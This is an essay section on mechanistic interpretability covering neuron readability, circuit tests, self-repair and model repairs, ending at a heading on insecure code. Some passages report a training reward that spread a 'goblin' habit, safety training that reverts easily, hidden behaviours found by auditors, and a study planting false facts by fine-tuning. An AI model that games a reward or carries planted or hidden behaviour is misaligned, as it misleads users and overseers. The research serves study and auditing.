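A convincing label is not enough to show that part of a network can be described on its own. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The usual statistical analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. Méloux and colleagues point out that several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can likewise give plausible explanations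 of networks whose weights are still random. Such a network has learned nothing, so an explanation of what it has learned must be wrong.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether the features were useful in practice. In March 2025 it reported using them to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds that were not in the detectors' training data. Detectors built from autoencoder features did worse than linear probes, which are weighted sums of the model's activity that researchers fit to labelled examples. Probes have the advantage of being built for one task, so their better results do not prove that the features are unreal, but they do suggest that the features had lost some of the relevant information. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues, describes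 its wider move away from reverse-engineering whole networks.

### The case that neurons were readable all along

Cammarata helped make the case against neurons as units of analysis by co-publishing the first supposed example of superposition in InceptionV1, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. He now thinks he and his colleagues misread it. If the network had stored the car feature in those neurons, some later neuron should have recovered it from their combination, and he found none that did.

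He also interprets the neuron for cats and cars differently. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest that summarised an MIT Technology Review article, he argues that the neuron responds to a V shape that both share.

His strongest evidence from images comes from retraining the network InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, which he blames on flaws in its design, made worse by weak tools. He retrained it with later design improvements, keeping the same size and training data, and found that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports that neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. Under the superposition hypothesis, the smaller versions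 should have packed unrelated things together.

Cammarata gives figures for language models from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. In current models a neuron's output can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and he treats these two "poles" separately because they often do different jobs. He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related jobs. He and his colleagues do not yet understand 2 to 4 per cent. He thinks most of the remaining confusion comes from the way neurons grow during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", went on to detect "diy", and ended up detecting "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the finished neuron might think its responses were unrelated.

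The 1.7 per cent and 90 per cent figures come from different models and different measures, so the jump between them is less dramatic than it looks. Cammarata says his own figure depends on how many weak responses he counts and on what he counts as "one thing", and he calls the essay a working hypothesis. Looking for a common thread is also risky, because a vague enough description can fit almost any set of inputs. "V shapes" is a better description than "cats and cars" only if researchers can also use it to predict how the neuron will respond to something new, such as a plain letter V.

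### Testing the descriptions

Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire, an AI company in San Francisco, ran tests of this kind. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Each layer of such a model contains many groups of neurons, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token (word fragment).

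They first tested how many neurons matter at any one time. For each token, they kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's selected experts and set the other 92.2 per cent to zero. The model's loss, its average penalty for poor predictions, rose by 2.9 per cent. Most of a neuron's influence came from its extreme outputs, roughly the top and bottom 3 per cent.

They then traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the cases into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, one neuron responds to Colorado and occasionally helps predict "tornado". Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

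Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote a short description of each, which the team tested in three ways:

- A language model that saw only the description had to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text. It was right 95 per cent of the time.
- A model used the description to predict the neuron's output token by token. The team removed the neuron, put the predicted outputs in its place, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. In the range where the neuron responds strongly, the answer was 73 per cent of the damage that any such repair could have undone.
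- A model used the description to write new text, and this text activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The third result is impressive, because a description that merely summarised old examples would probably not beat all of them. The 95 per cent figure is easier to overrate. Random text is an easy comparison, since a passage about Colorado looks nothing like most other passages. If a neuron responds strongly to one passage in 1,000 and the model wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest, it would flag about 51 of every 1,000 passages, and about 50 of those would be mistakes.

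Goodfire sells interpretability work, so it benefits if people believe networks are readable. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or a partnership. But outsiders can repeat the tests, because anyone can download the Qwen models.

In 2024, before Goodfire's papers came out, the non-profit research laboratory Transluce published automated descriptions of all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On Transluce's own measure of quality, these scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for descriptions written by people.

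*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published on Anthropic's alignment research blog, identifies a weakness in descriptions of this sort, which cover what activates a neuron but not its effect. One neuron in the Llama model responds to questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about the Gospel of John. The neuron makes the word "John" more likely, but the automated description did not mention John. Shone and Dunlap also report that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

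Neurons have given mixed results on practical tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Because they needed no labelled examples, testers can use them before they have examples of the behaviour they are looking for. Neurons also did about as well as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models given extra training.

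### Objections to the neuron results

The most detailed reply so far is *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by a group that writes as inneratom-ai (2026). Goodfire's sparsity figures came from a single model, so the group tested 23, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. They allowed the loss to rise by the same 2.9 per cent and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still needed about 20 times as many for each token.

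| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

These are all dense models, which have no router and use every neuron for every token. The mixture-of-experts model that Goodfire used did better, but it also has a shared expert that is always on, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. When inneratom-ai counted the shared expert, the proportion of active neurons that Goodfire had kept rose from 7.8 to about 18 per cent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that neurons look selective largely because the router has already sorted the tokens. The group has not yet checked whether this is also true of the model that Goodfire used.

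None of this shows that the neurons are hard to describe, and inneratom-ai have not yet tested Cammarata's 90 per cent figure. But a large network could have 286,000 neurons active on a single token, each with a clear function, and its computation would still be hard to follow. At one minute per neuron, a person would need more than six months without a break to go through them. Kathleen Creel raised this difficulty about parts that are "tiny, simple, and numerous".

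Other critics doubt that the essay changes much. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University sees it as little more than a guess and thinks the hard problems are as hard as before. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall state of the field. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which works on mathematical approaches to explaining networks, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

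In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the leading companies can say whether the findings hold for those companies' models, but considers it reasonable to expect some of the work to transfer. Cammarata reports similar results in open models with up to trillions of parameters, so size alone is unlikely to prevent the findings from transferring.

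### How much of a network someone would have to describe

Hilton's 0.01 per cent and Cammarata's 90 per cent could both be roughly right, because they measure different things. Cammarata counts neurons whose main job he can name, while Hilton is talking about how the network works. Someone could know the main job of nearly every neuron and still not know how the network produces its output. Cammarata says it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. Language models also have attention layers, which carry information from one place in the text to another and need their own explanations.

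How much of a network someone needs to describe depends on the purpose. Understanding a small part may be enough to trace a fault, provided the fault is in that part. The team that repaired CESM2 found the limit on ice crystals without explaining the rest of the model. To show that a network will never do something, such as help with an attack when a certain phrase appears, a tester has to account for everything that could produce the behaviour, so the 2 to 4 per cent of poles that nobody understands could matter more than all the others.

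Small gaps can also add up. If researchers understand 97 per cent of poles and an answer depends on 20 of them, chosen at random, the chance that they understand all 20 is 0.97 to the power of 20, or about 54 per cent. For an answer that depends on 100, it is about 5 per cent. These gaps probably matter less in real networks, since several neurons may do overlapping work, but a high score for single neurons does not imply an equally high score for whole answers.

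An average increase in loss can also hide large errors on a few tokens. If a model's loss is 2.0, an increase of 2.9 per cent adds an average of 0.058 per token. Every prediction might be slightly worse, which would be fine for most purposes. Or 99 tokens in 100 might be unchanged while the loss on the other one rises by 5.8, a serious failure that makes the correct token about 330 times less likely. Anyone relying on the simplified version therefore needs to know where the extra loss falls, especially whether it falls on inputs that matter for the intended use.

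So the share of a network that a tester must be able to describe would depend on the purpose of the validation. A tester who can describe only part of a network might still validate it for a narrow purpose by showing that the rest doesn't affect the behaviour in question. To show this, the tester has to remove or replace the undescribed part in the running network and check whether the behaviour stays the same.

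## Whether explanations built from parts survive experimental tests

To explain one behaviour of a network, researchers usually propose a circuit, a subset of its components and connections that they think produces the behaviour. They then test it by disabling parts of the network. If they are right, the behaviour should persist when they disable everything outside the circuit and disappear when they disable the circuit itself.

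In practice, the results can be hard to interpret because other components can compensate for a missing one, different circuits can pass the same tests, and the circuit that researchers find can change with the examples they use. Such an obstacle would make component-level understanding impossible only if it is Duhemian, meaning that no experiment on the network could show which part is responsible. It is technical if the right experiment exists but would take too many resources, or if nobody has done it well yet.

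### How researchers propose and test a circuit

The best-known circuit is in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is Mary, the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. They measured performance with logits, the scores the model gives each possible next word before turning them into probabilities. On average, the right name's logit was 3.56 higher than the wrong name's, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely.

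The team worked backwards from the answer through the model's 144 attention heads, the units that carry information from one word to another. To find out what a head did, they had to switch it off, and there are several ways to do that:

- Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. This can do damage that has nothing to do with the task, because later components may rely on the output's usual level.
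- Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over other inputs. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, which kept the grammar but removed the information about which name appeared twice.
- Activation patching copies in the component's output from another input. Path patching does this for a single connection between two components.

The values used to replace a component's output can reverse a test's conclusion. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) had a small language model pick the right capital city from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons therefore seemed to hold knowledge about capitals. But when Yavuz replaced their values with those from questions about other capitals, almost nothing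 changed. Their output was nearly the same for every question, so it could hardly have indicated which city to choose.

Wang and colleagues ended up with a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups. Some heads detect that John appears twice, others steer attention away from John, and three "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. To score a circuit like this one, researchers commonly use a measure of faithfulness:

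faithfulness = (m(C) − m(0)) / (m(M) − m(0))

Here m is performance on the task, measured with the whole model intact for m(M), only the circuit intact for m(C), and nothing intact for m(0). A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model, and 0 means that it does no better than the model with nothing intact. The 26 heads alone gave a logit difference of about 3.10, compared with 3.56 for the whole model, so if m(0) is zero, their score is 3.10 / 3.56, or about 0.87.

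A high score is weaker evidence than it seems. Wang and colleagues tried a simpler circuit that left out two of the seven groups, and its performance was even closer to the whole model's. Because the score is an average, a circuit that does too well on half the sentences and too badly on the rest can still get a 1. The score also compares only outputs. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call a match in outputs behavioural faithfulness, and distinguish it from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the explanation's steps to match the steps inside the model. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour.

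Later work has partly confirmed the 2022 circuit. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) re-examined the task using features from sparse autoencoders, and its results closely agreed with the original heads. It also found subtle differences between sentences that begin "Mary and John" and those that begin "John and Mary", which earlier studies had treated as the same. Other researchers have reported that the circuit fails systematically on some ordinary inputs.

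A circuit that an automatic method finds on one version of a task can transfer badly to another. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit found on sentences with two people had a faithfulness of only 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three. A negative score means the circuit performed worse than no circuit at all. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) points out that researchers have seldom looked for such failures in detail.

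### When other components compensate

Wang and colleagues tested their circuit by removing all three name movers at once. They expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads had begun copying the name instead, and the team added eight of these "backup name movers" to the circuit. Researchers call this kind of compensation "self-repair".

An invented example shows how self-repair misleads a tester who removes one component at a time.

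| Components removed | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| A | 8 |
| B | 10 |
| A and B | 0 |

Disabling A alone lowers the output from 10 to 8, and disabling B alone leaves it at 10, so testing them separately leaves 8 of the 10 points unexplained. Together, A and B account for all 10, because B can replace most of A's contribution but adds nothing while A is working. The tester would probably discard B and report a circuit that contains only A. That circuit would have a perfect faithfulness score, since the output stays at 10 without B. But it wrongly implies that the behaviour would vanish if A were disabled, when the network would still produce 8.

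Removing A and B together reveals the problem, so the tester could try every pair. With 100 components there are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs, which is manageable. But if A has two backups, the tester needs to remove three components at once, and there are 161,700 ways to do that. Testing all 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, or about 10³⁰, would take about 40 million billion years at a million tests per second.

Wang and colleagues could not test every subset of heads, so they searched for the ones most likely to expose flaws in the circuit. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and compared the results. When they chose heads at random or removed a whole group, the circuit and the model behaved similarly. They then built up the set of removed heads one at a time, choosing heads to make the gap between the two as large as possible. This search found sets that produced a gap of up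 to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference, so the circuit was still missing something important.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found self-repair in models trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Earlier researchers had guessed that dropout caused self-repair. The paper also found that removing one layer affected only a small number of later layers, so testers may be able to ignore many of the possible combinations of parts. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found self-repair in many attention heads in later layers, although the repair was usually incomplete.

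Some self-repair may come from components working as they always do, rather than reacting to damage. Suppose one component adds 10 to the score of the right answer, and another always subtracts 40 per cent of whatever the first one adds, for a total of 6. If a tester removes the first component, the second has nothing to subtract, so the total falls by 6 rather than 10. The model seems to have made up for 4 points of the loss, even though the second component followed the same rule throughout. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found a case like this in GPT-2 small, where two heads that normally lower the score of the name the model is about to predict lower it less once the name movers are gone. The paper attributes 39 per cent of the self-repair in this task to these two heads.

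Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this explains self-repair more generally. They studied four language models that judged whether statements were true, and weakened the main signal in steps instead of deleting it. A component that switched on only after a failure would show no change at first and then a jump. Instead, most responses followed a straight line:

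contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the main signal, "own" is what the component contributes without that signal, and γ is fixed. If γ is negative, the component counteracts the signal, and does so less as the signal weakens. γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of 81 neurons and other directions, and negative for 52 of those 68. Lines fitted to three steps also predicted the steps in between well. On the indirect-object task, the rule held for seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach.

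The study mainly covers one task with a one-word answer, so it does not show that all self-repair works this way. But Ahmad and colleagues could partly predict the size of γ from the network's weights before running any intervention. If that holds more widely, testers could use the weights to shortlist components to remove together.

Self-repair is therefore mainly a technical obstacle. A tester can establish whether B is a backup for A by removing both, and can do this for any pair in a network. But the tester cannot try every combination, and so cannot prove that no other backup exists. There is also no single correct way to divide the credit between A and B, so self-repair makes Lenhard and Winsberg's stricter "analytic understanding" unattainable.

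### When many explanations fit

Even an exhaustive search might not produce a single explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. In their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons computes "exclusive or", which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. This function can be built from simpler logical steps in many ways, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

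The team searched in two directions, first by listing every circuit in the network and running each one with everything else removed. They found 85 circuits that computed the function perfectly. For each one, they then looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates that matched the neurons' actual values, and found an average of 536, or 45,543 in total.

In the other direction, they began with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that might carry out the steps of each. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change to the neurons, and checked whether the algorithm and the network gave the same output. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways of matching them to the network.

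As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations grew from 38 to 910,000 in the first kind of search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions. The team also trained a much larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

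These counts somewhat overstate the disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm but place it in different neurons. The networks are also tiny compared with a language model and perform simple tasks. But the team is right that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger networks has to show why.

Stricter tests can eliminate some rival explanations. In their paper on dead salmon, Méloux and colleagues describe a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two neurons and outputs 1 if either neuron is 1. A circuit with only neuron A reproduces every output, and so does a circuit with only neuron B. The two are the same size, so preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them. But if a tester sets A to 0 while the input is 1, the real network still outputs 1 because of B, while the circuit with only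 A outputs 0. Doing the same to B rules out the circuit with only B, which leaves only the circuit with both neurons.

Something similar happens in trained language models. Researchers at Goodfire showed that removing 18 neurons from a model made it answer "Simba" instead of "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. To find out how many neurons such a change needs, Yavuz selected 12 neurons for each of several two-step questions in three smaller models, and gave them the values they had when the model answered only the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). The model then usually gave the first step's answer instead of the second's. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. On the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the model's preferred answer,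 two subsets with no neurons in common could each do so alone. Showing that one set of neurons causes an answer therefore doesn't rule out that another set does too.

Of the obstacles, this one most resembles the problem Duhem described. Tests of outputs alone give no reason to prefer any of the 85 circuits over the others. Intervening on neurons rules out some explanations, but the two algorithms for "exclusive or" had already passed such tests. Méloux and colleagues suggest also requiring an explanation to account for the neurons it leaves out. This would rule out more explanations, but nobody has shown that it would always leave exactly one.

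### When the circuit changes with the data

Most automatic methods estimate how much each connection matters on each example, average the estimates, and keep the connections that score above some cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.50 and two connections score 0.51 and 0.49, a slightly different set of examples could easily lead the method to keep the second instead of the first. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that the resulting circuits changed substantially in this way, even when researchers only paraphrased the prompts. Part of the variation remained when they measured each connection's effect exactly instead of using a fast approximation, although the computation required limited this check to GPT-2 small and two tasks.

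Two unstable circuits may still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five language models a simple copying task, in which a sequence of words appears twice and the model has to supply the word that came next the first time. They varied how common the words were and found 75 circuits. Circuits for common and rare words looked different, and larger models seemed to have more connections specific to one kind of word.

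But the circuits worked almost as well on the other kinds of words. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of them shared were enough to recover at least 99 per cent of their performance. The circuits differed largely because the search method has to choose among interchangeable connections. Makou and colleagues also found that a common way of testing circuits hides such differences, because it keeps every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit. This raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

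*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied the researcher's choices as well as the data. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to document how high-risk systems work, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would file compatible accounts of the same model. The study ran 15,840 combinations of published settings on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, which a fixed rule turned into a short statement about the model. Pairs of statements disagreed 73 per cent of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common in the late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of its connections, and the circuits also behaved differently.

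The comparison is harsh, because a third of the circuits contained just ten of the model's 32,491 connections, and it is hard to see how so few could do what the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found do. When Mahale compared circuits of the same size and looked only at which layers were responsible, disagreement fell to 27 per cent, against 38 per cent for random circuits. So the methods do find something, but not reliably enough for an auditor to depend on them.

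The most direct attempt to fix the instability is a method by Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*. They take any existing search method and run it on 1,000 random versions of the data, deleting each example with a fixed probability p. A component goes into the circuit if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs, after allowing for sampling error. If the runs do not agree clearly enough either way, the method makes no decision and leaves the component out. They prove that, with 99.9 per cent confidence, each decision to include or exclude a component would stay the same after any r changes to the data, where

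r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

The image experiments used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives 1.17 and rounds down to r = 1. The guarantee therefore covers adding, removing or replacing a single image. Covering five changes with the same τ would require deleting about 89 per cent of the examples in each run, leaving few examples for the search unless the dataset is large. With larger datasets, the guarantees covered up to 59 changes.

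The certified circuits were also smaller. On three language tasks in GPT-2 small, they matched the perfect accuracy of the ordinary circuits with 38 to 75 per cent fewer connections. In a network that recognises objects in photographs, they kept about 34 per cent of the components, compared with 70 per cent for the ordinary circuits, and accuracy rose from 83 to 95 per cent. The components that the method left out often responded to things that appear alongside the object, such as the wrist under a digital watch.

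However, the accuracy figures for images need careful interpretation. On one set of difficult photographs, the certified circuits scored 94 per cent, while the complete network scored 7 per cent, so the circuits cannot be a faithful account of what the network does with those photographs. Anani and colleagues also tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a "crocodile" circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would have scored 100 per cent.

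The guarantee covers only changes to the data. It does not establish that the circuit is the only one that fits, or that another search method would find it. A method that always misses backup components will miss them in all 1,000 runs, so the certified circuit will be stable but incomplete. The largest language model in the study was GPT-2 small, which is tiny by current standards.

Instability caused by the data is a technical obstacle, and *Certified Circuits* shows how to reduce it. Disagreement caused by the analyst's settings looks more like Duhem's problem, because each test checks the circuit together with an ablation method and a scoring measure. But researchers can change one setting at a time to see which matters. Mahale did this and found that the scoring measure mattered most, although 59 per cent of pairs still disagreed when it was held constant.

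### Networks with a planted mechanism

When two methods disagree about how a trained network works, researchers have no known correct answer to check them against. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) says there is still no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real language model. Some researchers therefore build networks whose mechanism they already know. The tool Tracr turns a short program into the weights of a network, so researchers know which component carries out each step. They can then count how many of the right connections a search method finds and how many wrong ones it adds.

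Networks built this way look very different from trained ones, so a method that works on them may fail on trained networks. *InterpBench* (2024) addresses this by training a network to carry out the same program with the same circuit, but with weights and activity closer to those of an ordinary network. *MIB* (2025), another benchmark, points out that such tests are still limited to programs simple enough for people to write.

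In a related check of their own methods, Makou and colleagues trained small networks on a task with two rules. After one cue, the network had to copy a word from the prompt, and after another it had to ignore the prompt and use a memorised pairing. In six of the networks, direct ablation confirmed that the rules relied on different groups of components. The team's methods correctly found that the circuits differed both in their connections and in what they did. This makes it less likely that the methods missed a difference between common and rare words.

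Success on a case like this shows that the methods can tell two clearly separate mechanisms apart, which is much easier than recovering every connection of one mechanism, including its backups. Researchers have good reason to distrust a method that fails on a planted circuit, but even one that succeeds may go wrong on a behaviour that nobody knows how to program.

### Whether several explanations are a problem

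Some researchers doubt that an explanation has to be unique. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that interpretations cannot be unique, because each depends on a chosen level of detail. A route can be described as a list of streets or as "north, then east", and both are correct. Méloux and colleagues mention that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make identical predictions. On this view, people should judge an explanation by whether it helps them predict and control the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue instead that each network has a single ideal explanation, given by its own internal steps.

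The pragmatic view is reasonable, but it sets a higher standard than it may seem to, because two explanations are harmless alternatives only if they agree about the effects of interventions as well as about outputs. In the network with two copying neurons, "A does it" and "B does it" both predict every output, but neither is a complete explanation, because each wrongly predicts what happens when a tester disables the neuron it names. Many of the rival circuits in these studies have never been tested this way.

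The indirect-object circuit did lead to a useful prediction of this kind. It relies on detecting which name appears twice, so Wang and colleagues expected the model to make more errors if both names did. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the extra sentence repeated John's name instead, the figure was only 0.4 per cent. They admit that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit, and that they do not fully understand what the heads do in the new sentences. Still, they used the circuit to find the weakness, even though it was incomplete.

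An explanation built from parts may be good enough for repairing a fault, but it cannot show that a behaviour won't occur. Two explanations can predict the same results for every intervention tried so far but different results for the next one, and a backup mechanism that nobody has found could still produce the behaviour.

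## What happens elsewhere in a network when one behaviour is fixed

A developer who finds a fault in a language model can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the right behaviour. They can also edit particular weights or add a standing instruction to every request. Or they can correct the training process for the next version, although a new version often starts from an existing base model and may inherit its faults. Lenhard and Winsberg would expect such fixes to pile up as kludges and become entrenched, as they say happens in climate models.

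### The goblin instruction

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a small fault that the company tried to fix in several of these ways. After the release of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 per cent. A few months later, staff noticed that an optional personality called "Nerdy" produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses mentioned goblins at about 78 times the rate of other responses. The cause was a reward that OpenAI had used in training to encourage a nerdy style. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets staff checked, this reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than to other answers to the same problem.

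The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but during training, mentions of the creatures also rose without that personality, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI thinks the habit spread partly because developers reused the model's answers as examples in later training.

OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training, so developers added an instruction to OpenAI's coding product. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction, which appeared twice in the prompt, was not to mention goblins, pigeons or various other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

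The instruction fits the definition of a kludge fairly well. It improved one model's output but left the habit in the weights, and an engineer who didn't know the history would find it baffling. Removing the reward was a principled repair rather than a kludge, because OpenAI knew why it would help. OpenAI traced the habit to the reward by examining the training process, without identifying any component of the network, so a principled repair does not always require understanding individual components.

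Fine-tuning is harder to classify as a kludge or a proper repair, because that depends on whether it only covers up the fault or removes the cause.

### Whether fine-tuning removes an ability or hides it

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied this in small models whose abilities they knew in advance. Some were networks built with Tracr, and others learned simple tasks from artificial data. In one task, a model that could count one letter in a string, say "a", had to learn to count another, say "b". The team made some of the fine-tuning examples misleading by giving them all the same surplus of b's over a's. If there were always three more b's, the model could get these examples right by counting the a's and adding three, but that method would fail on any string with a different surplus.

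"Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks" reports that fine-tuning rarely changed a model's original ability. It usually added a small transformation on top, which the paper calls a "wrapper". Removing a few weights or neurons, or training for a few steps on the original task, was often enough to bring the old behaviour back. The results were similar in language models trained on simple children's stories.

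*Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models* (2024) supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained models on random answers to make them forget a skill, but a linear probe could still read the right answers from the models' internal activity about as well as before.

Safety training may be similarly shallow. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) reports that training a model back towards an earlier state is easier than training it forwards. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) adds that models with more safety training can revert faster when later examples conflict with that training.

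A wrapper can be a kludge, but Jain and colleagues often found these wrappers in a few specific places and removed them, so they do not support the claim that nobody can separate a network's parts. The greater danger is that a developer who tests only the outputs will wrongly think the old ability has gone.

### Editing a single fact

Weight editing seems to offer a more precise repair. Researchers use causal tracing to find where a model stores a fact. In one example, GPT-J, an open language model, gives a probability of 0.923 that the Space Needle is in Seattle. When researchers add random noise to the model's representation of "Space Needle", the probability falls to 0.001. They then restore the original outputs of a few neighbouring layers at a time. The layers that bring back most of the probability are supposed to hold the fact. An editing method such as ROME then slightly changes the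 weights of one layer so that the model gives a different answer.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether edits worked best where tracing had located the fact. Across 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, they found almost no relationship. At layer 6, the layer ROME normally edits, the correlation between the tracing result and the edit's success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

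Facts may still have a location, even if edits work elsewhere. A plumber can stop a tap from dripping by closing any valve upstream, wherever the worn washer is. ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so a successful edit at one layer is weak evidence that the fact was stored there. Barez and colleagues report that ROME and a related early method, MEMIT, also substantially damaged models' general abilities, but that the newer methods AlphaEdit and CrispEdit have largely reduced this damage.

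Changing one fact in a model should also change the answers that depend on it, so an edit that leaves everything else alone can still fail. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. One was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. A model that had fully absorbed the change would use the higher temperature in all three.

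AlphaEdit did poorly on these tests. It often inserted one aspect of a fact without changing the rest to match. The comparison was somewhat unfair, because the team had written a detailed story around each fact and had to break that story into single-sentence edits for AlphaEdit.

Fine-tuning worked much better. The team generated 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated the false fact as true, and mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The model trained on this mix usually applied the fact in related tasks and kept to it when another model argued against it. Facts that contradicted basic science were less stable. A model trained to treat gravity as an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could also identify the law as false when asked to find errors in a text.

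This broader method also tended to make the model bring up the planted fact in answers to unrelated questions, unless training included the ordinary web pages and a special marker at the start of each synthetic document.

### Insecure code and the toxic persona

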